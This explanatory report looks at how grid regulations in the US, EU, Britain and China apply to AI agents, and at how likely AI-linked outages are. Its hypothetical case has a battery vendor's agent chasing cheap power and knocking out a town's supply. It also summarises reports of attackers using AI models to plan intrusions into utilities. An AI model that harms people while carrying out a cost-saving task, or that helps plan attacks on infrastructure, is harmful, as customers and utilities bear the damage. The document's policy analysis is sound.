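NERC's standard PER-003 requires control rooms to staff their real-time positions with certified system operators. NERC defines a system operator as an individual, so an agent can't fill one of these positions. The standard doesn't prohibit a certified operator from following an agent's advice, or software from sending setpoints by itself, as automatic generation control has done for decades.

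Another standard, TOP-001, requires transmission operators to keep their area reliable and to ensure that a real-time assessment of the grid's present condition, and of what would happen if something failed, takes place at least every 30 minutes. NERC's definition lets an outside service provide this assessment, so an agent could probably run it too. But if the agent left out a power line, the transmission operator would still be responsible for the result. NERC is revising the definition in response to FERC directives that don't concern AI agents (PJM, 2026).

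TOP-010 requires a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software has stopped, which is the failure that left Ohio's operators without alarms in 2003. The requirement may not cover an agent that only summarises the alarms.

### Access, changes and suppliers

NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover the security of grid control systems. They classify these systems as high, medium or low impact, and most of the rules below apply only to the first two groups.

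| Subject | Standards | Main requirement | Problem with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | CIP-004, CIP-005, CIP-007 | Background checks and training for staff; controls on accounts and remote access | Checks designed for people don't fit an agent with its own account |
| Configuration changes | CIP-010 | A record of approved software and settings, with checks on changes | The model can change while the record stays the same |
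| Supply chain | CIP-013 | A plan for managing vendors' security risks | A secure vendor can still sell an agent that makes bad decisions |
| Network monitoring | CIP-015 | Detection of unusual traffic inside the control network | A harmful command can look like normal traffic |

Remote access illustrates the first problem. CIP-005 requires extra protection, including multi-factor authentication, when a person logs in from outside. NERC's definition of this kind of access excludes communication between systems. An agent that logs in and works through the screens like a human dispatcher fits neither description well.

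CIP-010, the rule on configuration changes, has a more serious gap. Under it, a utility records items such as the operating system, installed software versions and open network ports. If the utility's agent uses a model on a vendor's server, the vendor can replace the model without changing any of these. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that the utility's change process may never detect the update. The utility can close this gap itself by requiring the vendor to keep the model fixed until the utility has tested the new version.

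The standards are also changing slowly. In March 2026 FERC approved revised versions of 11 CIP standards, partly to accommodate software that isn't tied to one machine. They take effect on 1 July 2028, although companies may adopt them early, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). Until then, most utilities will follow the older versions. CIP-015 is already in effect, but NERC CIP Information, an unofficial website, reports that companies don't have to comply until October 2028.

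One part of the March order could matter for AI products that a utility can't configure. NERC had proposed that if a system can't meet certain requirements, the company could choose an equally effective alternative on its own. NERC's example was a "black box" device with few settings. FERC objected that nobody would oversee these exceptions, and ordered NERC to set criteria for them and make companies report when they use them.

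### Which facilities do the rules leave out?

NERC's standards cover the bulk electric system, which broadly means equipment at 100 kilovolts or higher. This excludes local distribution, according to a FERC notice. NERC has extended registration to some smaller solar, wind and battery plants, but only those that total at least 20 megavolt-amperes and connect at 60 kilovolts or more.

A 5 kW home battery is thousands of times too small to have to register. This makes sense for one battery, but the 100,000 batteries in an earlier example could together change the grid's balance by 1 GW, more than many power stations that have to register. The company that controls the batteries may still not have to.

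Even on the bulk grid, low-impact systems face lighter rules. Some smaller companies run their generation control centres in the cloud, and these centres move from low to medium impact at 1,500 MW, according to Folkerth (2026) in *Project 2023-09 Risk Management for Third-Party Cloud Services*. An agent at a 1,400 MW centre would therefore face fewer checks than one at a 1,500 MW centre. In a roadmap quoted by the American Public Power Association, NERC calls the growing share of equipment outside the medium- and high-impact rules a security risk.

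NERC is tightening the low-impact rules. CIP-003-9, which has applied since April 2026, adds controls on vendors' remote access, according to Certrec's *Most Significant NERC CIP Updates for 2026*. A later version will require better password protection and intrusion detection. Both versions should make it harder for an outsider to take over an agent, but they do little about an agent that makes a mistake with access the utility gave it.

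State regulators oversee most local networks. Arizona's regulator has asked utilities how they use AI in forecasting, buying electricity and planning, and New York's regulator ordered regular reports in September. Connecticut may follow. None of these inquiries limits what an agent may do.

### What changes when the agent runs in the cloud?

Many LLM agents depend on a model in a vendor's data centre, an arrangement the CIP standards don't accommodate. Folkerth explains that the standards require companies to identify and protect particular devices, while a cloud customer buys a service that may move between machines. Alrich writes in *Waist deep in the Big Muddy* that larger utilities can't run grid control systems in the cloud without risking violations of many CIP requirements.

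NERC's drafting team tried to extend the existing standards to cover the cloud, but gave up in August 2025 because too much would have had to change. It is now writing a parallel set of standards, the "100-series". A utility could keep following the old rules for systems on its own premises but would have to use the new ones for anything with a cloud component. The new rules would state objectives, and each utility would write a security plan explaining how it meets them. HSI's *NERC CIP 100 Series* (2026) reports that NERC had adopted none of these standards by August 2026.

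The old rules therefore keep most cloud-based agents away from the controls of large grids, though nobody wrote them for that purpose. The 100-series would remove this obstacle. Its security plans would be a good place to require tests after every model change and limits on an agent's commands, but a utility could also write a plan that covers only hacking.

### When is grid AI "high-risk" in the EU?

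The EU's AI Act puts its strictest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems. These include, under Annex III, AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity. Not every AI system in critical infrastructure is high-risk, however, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) points out.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. Its preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure more narrowly, as those that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the system to function, such as systems that monitor water pressure.

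AI that disconnects an overheating transformer would probably be high-risk. An agent that charges batteries when power is cheap probably wouldn't be, even if a mistake could black out a town. An agent that dispatches power stations is harder to classify. Its failure could endanger people, which fits the definition, but the grid needs dispatch to function, so it doesn't match the preamble's description. The Act also exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, which would probably cover an agent that only summarises outage requests.

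The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document it, make it keep logs, design it so that people can oversee it, and show that it is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. A utility that uses the system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it and keep the logs for at least six months. A utility that turns a general-purpose agent into a safety component becomes the provider and takes on the provider's heavier duties.

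These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU amended the Act and moved the date to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have the necessary standards and guidelines before the duties began.

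Two EU cybersecurity laws also apply. The more important one for an agent's mistakes is NIS2, a directive that requires electricity companies to report significant incidents even if no attacker was involved. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. NIS2 also covers medium-sized and larger companies that combine or store power from many customers. The other law, the cybersecurity code for electricity, adds risk assessments and supply-chain controls for companies whose failure could disrupt power flows between countries, so it would rarely matter for a fault in one town.

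### Guidance in Britain and network rules in China

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, has chosen not to write binding rules for AI. In *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), updated in May, it considers the existing rules appropriate and adds voluntary good practice. It advises companies to compare AI with conventional technology, work out how the AI could fail and what else that failure would affect, and consider an independent system to keep equipment safe.

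The guidance is firmest on responsibility. A company can't pass accountability to its AI supplier, and it is no less to blame for a breach because AI caused it. Ofgem can fine a regulated company up to 10% of its turnover and order it to compensate consumers.

Energy UK (2025), an industry body, found an earlier draft too prescriptive and wanted "should be" changed to "could be" in places. It objected, for example, that the draft expected companies to appoint an AI officer. The current version only asks them to consider the benefits of appointing one. Companies can also discuss a planned use with experts in Ofgem's AI Reg Lab. Lab participants agreed in July 2026 that AI should support investment decisions but people should make them, though Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026) states that this is not the regulator's own position.

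China regulates network layout much more directly. A 2024 regulation requires power companies to separate their control systems from their office systems with certified one-way isolation devices. An agent on the office side could read exported data but would have great difficulty sending a command to a breaker.

### A vendor's agent and 6,000 home batteries

Suppose a battery vendor's AI agent manages 6,000 home batteries in one town. To buy electricity at a low price, it changes their settings so that they all start charging at 18:00. At 5 kW each, they add 30 MW of demand to a local network with only 20 MW of spare capacity. Relays disconnect the overloaded transformers, and 40,000 customers lose power for three hours.

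The vendor is in the best position to prevent this, because it could limit how many batteries switch at once, but its legal duty to protect the grid is weak almost everywhere. In the US, NERC's standards don't cover the local network, so prevention depends on state rules and the utility's terms for connecting customers' batteries. In the EU, the agent probably isn't a safety component, so the AI Act's main duties wouldn't apply. NIS2 would require a large enough vendor to manage risks to its computer systems.

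In Britain, the local network company has a licence that imposes duties on it. The vendor may have no licence, in which case Ofgem would have much less power over it. Ofgem's guidance describes almost this situation, including battery automation that causes cascading shutdowns, but the guidance is voluntary.

**Who must report it?** US federal rules may not require anyone to report this outage. Companies covered by NERC's event-reporting standard, EOP-004, must report a loss of at least 200 or 300 MW of demand, depending on their size. The Department of Energy's form has a threshold of more than 50,000 customers losing power for an hour. This outage would fall below both thresholds. NERC's cyber-incident standard, CIP-008, covers malicious or suspicious events on the bulk grid, and RTO Insider's *CIP* (2026) reports that NERC received only one qualifying report in 2025.

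The local utility would probably have to tell its state regulator about the outage, but it might know only that demand jumped at 18:00, not that an agent had changed the settings. In the EU, the network company would probably have to report under NIS2, and so would the vendor if it was large enough. That would give the authorities a better chance of learning the cause.

**Who pays?** Mondaq's briefing lists several ways to sue after an AI failure in the US. A claimant could argue that the vendor sold a defective product, or that the company using the AI was negligent in testing or supervising it. A third theory, strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, would be hard to apply to home batteries. Most customers would find any claim difficult, because US utilities often limit their own liability for power cuts and courts are reluctant to compensate a shop for lost sales when nothing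 was physically damaged. Insurance may not help the vendor, because some policies exclude losses from AI or cyber incidents.

From 9 December 2026, a new EU directive on defective products explicitly covers software, including AI. It covers injury and damage to property or data, so a household whose battery caught fire because of a defective update could claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence. It does not cover inconvenience, such as losing power for three hours.

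In Britain, a three-hour power cut is too short to qualify for the standard compensation that network companies pay after long outages. Ofgem's *Understanding AI in the energy sector* explains that households can take disputes with suppliers and network companies to the Energy Ombudsman. A battery vendor may be neither, and could therefore cause such a power cut and pay very little for it, unless it owes more under its contracts with the network company or its customers.

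### Do AI agents need rules of their own?

Ofgem argues that AI-specific rules would have to anticipate every situation, which is very difficult when the technology changes so quickly. Rules about outcomes instead require a company to keep the grid safe, whether it uses an AI agent, a spreadsheet or an engineer. The EU's experience partly supports this argument. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but the high-risk duties for electricity will start more than three years later because the detailed standards weren't ready.

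On the other side, William Tong, Connecticut's attorney general, says that AI adoption is outpacing the ability to understand and control its risks, WSHU reports. Ofgem accepts in its guidance that AI systems, unlike conventional software, "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". That weakens the case for relying on outcomes alone, because a regulator may learn only after a blackout that an agent was unsafe. A rule that doesn't mention AI can also fit it badly, as the CIP standards do, because they were written with people and devices in mind.

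The larger problem in the home-battery case is that the rules may not cover the agent. An AI-specific law may not apply because the agent's purpose is to save money, and the grid rules do not apply because each battery is small. A technology-neutral rule for any company that can switch, say, 50 MW of customers' equipment would cover the vendor whether it used an AI agent or a badly written timer. FERC's July order is a precedent, which POWER describes as opening the door to registering data centres themselves, after decades in which reliability rules mostly covered the companies that supply power.

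Some AI-specific rules would still be worth adding. Regulators could treat a switch to a new model as a configuration change, even when the model runs on a vendor's server. They could also require companies to report serious errors by an agent when no attacker was involved. Regulators could write both rules without predicting how the technology will develop.

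## Has AI caused a grid outage, and how likely is one?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of an AI agent causing a grid outage. This is weak evidence that agents are safe, because few are authorised to control equipment and outage reports could easily miss an agent's role. If an agent does cause an outage, it will probably be local. A regional cascade is less likely, and a long national blackout is much less likely still. Nobody has the data to estimate any of these probabilities reliably.

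### Outages in 2025 and 2026

The International Energy Agency's *Electricity 2026* (2026) describes the major outages of 2025 and doesn't attribute any of them to AI. POWER Magazine's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025* (2026) sorts 15 major blackouts from that year into seven kinds of cause, such as extreme weather and faulty protection, and AI isn't one of them. Loken (2026), in *Blackout Watch News*, lists causes of outages from March to May 2026 that range from cyclones to copper theft, and doesn't list AI.

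| Outage | Effect | Reported cause |
|---|---|---|
| Heathrow Airport, March 2025 | Airport closed for a day | Transformer fire, probably due to moisture |
| Cuba, September 2025 | Nationwide blackout | False steam reading shut down the largest generating unit |
| Yucatán, Mexico, September 2025 | More than 2 million customers lost power | Maintenance on high-voltage lines |
| Cuba, March 2026 | Second nationwide blackout in a week | A major power plant disconnected |

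The Cuban outage of September 2025 is the closest example to what a faulty AI controller might cause. POWER Magazine reports that a false signal of overheated steam made the boiler's control system shut down a 330 MW unit, and the national grid then collapsed. An AI agent acting on a bad sensor reading could shut down a unit in the same way. But most of the damage was due to the state of Cuba's grid, which has old power stations and almost no reserves. A large grid with N-1 security should survive the loss of 330 MW without cutting anyone off.

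The agents that utilities use today are more likely to contribute to an outage through maintenance. Poor communication during maintenance projects cut power to 250,000 homes and businesses in the Wyoming region in November 2025, according to a report covered in *Wyoming authorities call on Rocky Mountain Power to explain role* (Bleizeffer, 2026). An agent at CAISO, for example, could contribute to a similar outage without any control rights if it left one maintenance job out of its outage summary.

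A cyberattack reportedly shut down a British power plant for four days in August 2026 but did not affect the country's wider power supply. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) doesn't describe any specific use of AI in the attack.

### Why the record could be incomplete

Few agents have had the chance to cause an outage directly. If ten agents had each controlled grid equipment for a year without causing one, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 outages per agent per year, by the formula for failure-free tests. This example is hypothetical, but there is no sign that real agents have accumulated enough operating time to rule out a rate that utilities would find unacceptable.

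Outage reports could also omit an agent's role. If a dispatcher followed an agent's bad advice, investigators might record an operator error, and if an agent entered a wrong relay setting, they might record a protection fault. Some public explanations give even less detail. When parts of Nigeria lost power on 20 November 2026, the grid operator blamed the tripping of four transmission lines, as Nairametrics' *NISO blames line trips for Friday’s power disruption, rules out grid collapse* (2026) reports, but that does not explain why the lines tripped. There is no reason to suspect AI in that case, but the same explanation would also fit an outage in which an agent had sent the commands to disconnect the lines.

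The record is therefore fairly good evidence that AI didn't cause the big blackouts that experts investigated in detail, such as those in Spain and Chile. It is poor evidence about small outages, which often get no public investigation and may fall below reporting thresholds.

### The technology outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, a series of failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator (FAA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), among others, but none was a grid outage. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the government and several of the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Microsoft said that "AI / agents" did not cause its outage.

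The published explanations for the outages are mostly ordinary. Microsoft found a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and Apple blamed an internal update. At the FAA, a contractor installed a router that then flooded the air traffic network with data, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). This caused the longest nationwide halt to departures in 25 years.

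AI is indirectly connected to at least one of the failures. AI models are finding far more software flaws than people used to, so organisations have far more fixes to install. Microsoft's November release addressed 1,235 flaws, compared with 63 a year earlier. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including at the NSA, were not restarting properly after such fixes. Observer's columnist, who advises technology executives, suspects that pressure on overworked staff contributed to some of the other outages, but acknowledges having no inside knowledge of them.

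Utilities also have to choose between installing a fix quickly and testing it first. If the EMS failed to restart after a fix, customers would normally keep their power at first, because relays and governors don't depend on the EMS. But dispatchers would lose their contingency analysis, as the regional coordinator did before the 2003 blackout. A failed fix like this is probably the most realistic way for AI to contribute to an outage at a utility that doesn't use AI itself.

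### Gartner's forecast for 2028

Gartner (2026), a business research and advisory firm, predicted in February that by 2028 misconfigured AI will "shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country" (the G20 is a group of major economies). The forecast covers AI in any system that interacts with the physical world, including factories, robots and drones, so it isn't specific to power grids or AI agents.

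Gartner doesn't define a shutdown, so its forecast is hard to check. If misconfigured AI had caused Heathrow's one-day closure in 2025, Gartner could reasonably have said the forecast had come true, even though most of Britain kept its electricity. But if the forecast means the shutdown of a whole national grid, even the Yucatán outage, which affected more than 2 million customers in a G20 country, would have been too small. "By 2028" could also mean before the year starts or before it ends.

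The announcement gives no data, past case or probability to support the word "will". It argues that AI models are so opaque that even their developers can't always predict the effect of a small configuration change. That is a good reason to worry, and the wrong relay settings in Britain and Chile show that misconfiguration can make an outage worse even without AI. But the announcement doesn't estimate how often such an error would get past a utility's other safeguards, or explain why it would happen by 2028 rather than 2035.

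Gartner's example is a predictive model that mistakes demand for instability and disconnects customers across whole regions or countries. This could happen only if a utility let the model disconnect customers by itself. In 2025, ERCOT listed even using AI to advise on such disconnections as only a potential use. The example describes a design utilities should avoid, but it isn't evidence that they have built it.

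Gartner recommends a secure override switch, testing every change in a full model of the network, and monitoring that can reverse a bad change. These precautions are sensible even if Gartner's forecast is wrong, though the override would help least in a cascade as fast as Spain's.

### Could attackers use AI to cause a much larger blackout?

*AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that an unknown attacker used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models during an intrusion at a Mexican water utility in early 2026 but failed to get into its operational technology. In August, US officials warned that hackers were using an AI-generated script in attacks on American water systems, although *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports only limited disruption. The same article describes tests by the security company Frenos in which three of ten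 AI models produced successful plans for attacks on industrial systems in about 90% of attempts. The plans were not carried out on working equipment.

A catastrophic attack on the grid would be much harder. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe for the AI policy research group GovAI, examines an attack that causes $100 billion in economic damage. The report estimates that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week to cause that much damage. That is 700 million person-days without electricity, at an average cost of about $143 each.

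GovAI estimates that this scenario, at 700 million person-days, would cause roughly 10,000 times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid. That implies about 70,000 person-days for the largest such attack, equivalent to 280,000 people losing power for six hours. The 2025 Iberian blackout would have reached about 33 million person-days, one-twentieth of the scenario's total, if all 50 million people had been without power for the full 16 hours that restoration took at most.

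The report considers two ways to reach this scale: physically damaging critical equipment, or starting a cascade and then keeping the grid from recovering. It finds that in both cases attackers are limited mainly by their ability to organise many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets, rather than by any single technical step. An AI model that excelled at one part of the work would therefore remove only one of many obstacles.

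This constraint also makes an accident on that scale unlikely, because a faulty agent has no plan to stop operators from restarting the grid. Shared software is the main exception. If hundreds of sites used the same agent, one bad update could reach all of them without anyone coordinating it.

GovAI concludes that AI companies and governments shouldn't use the $100 billion scenario to decide when to introduce costly safeguards specific to it. AI that let less skilled attackers cause that much damage would probably create more serious dangers elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but the prospect of retaliation discourages them. The retaliation argument is much weaker during a war, and the report applies it only outside active conflict.

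Attacks causing $10 billion in damage appear qualitatively easier, so the report describes them as a more useful warning level. A state might also prefer a smaller attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which about 1 million customers lose power and the attacker wants to cause billions of dollars in losses without doing enough damage to make retaliation certain.

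### Local outage, regional cascade or national blackout?

The chance of an outage depends on its size, because a larger one needs more safeguards to fail.

| Scale | What would make it more likely | What would make it less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Local outage lasting hours | Agents that can switch equipment or change settings; wrong records | Narrow permissions; a physical check of each command |
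| Regional cascade | Small reserves; several lines out of service; the same agent at many companies | N-1 security; correct relay settings; limits on the agents' combined actions |
| National blackout lasting days | Damaged equipment; failed restarts; a coordinated attack | Spare transformers; tested black-start plans; staff who can work without the agent |

A single bad command can cause a local outage, for example by opening the line that supplies a town while its backup is out for maintenance. Such outages will become more likely as utilities give agents more control, unless checks on the agents improve as quickly. Even a local outage can be expensive if it cuts power to an important customer, as when a substation fire closed Heathrow and affected more than 300,000 passengers.

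A bad command can cause a regional cascade only if the grid has too little margin to absorb it. Even without AI, small events are much more common than large ones. WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, recorded nine events serious enough to categorise in the last quarter of 2025, and only one was in the most severe category. Agents' mistakes would probably follow a similar pattern if they were independent. If the agents shared a model or a database, large events would make up a bigger share.

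The risk of an outage also depends on the condition of the grid, which utilities can't improve just by choosing a better agent. NERC's *North American bulk power system performed reliably in 2025* (2026) finds that conventional power stations were unexpectedly out of service 9.2% of the time, compared with a historical norm of 7–8%. This leaves fewer reserves, so an agent's mistake that would be harmless in normal conditions could start a cascade during a cold week.

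For a national blackout to last days, something would also have to prevent the grid from restarting. Spain, Portugal and Chile all restored their grids within a day, according to the IEA. The longest outages on its list followed storms that destroyed equipment. In Ireland, Storm Éowyn left 39,000 people without power for a week, and the local network company had to replace 3,000 poles. After Hurricane Melissa, some Jamaicans had no power for more than three weeks.

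To cause a national blackout lasting a week, an agent would have to damage large transformers at many sites or repeatedly disrupt the restart. A wrong command seldom causes that kind of damage if the protective relays work.
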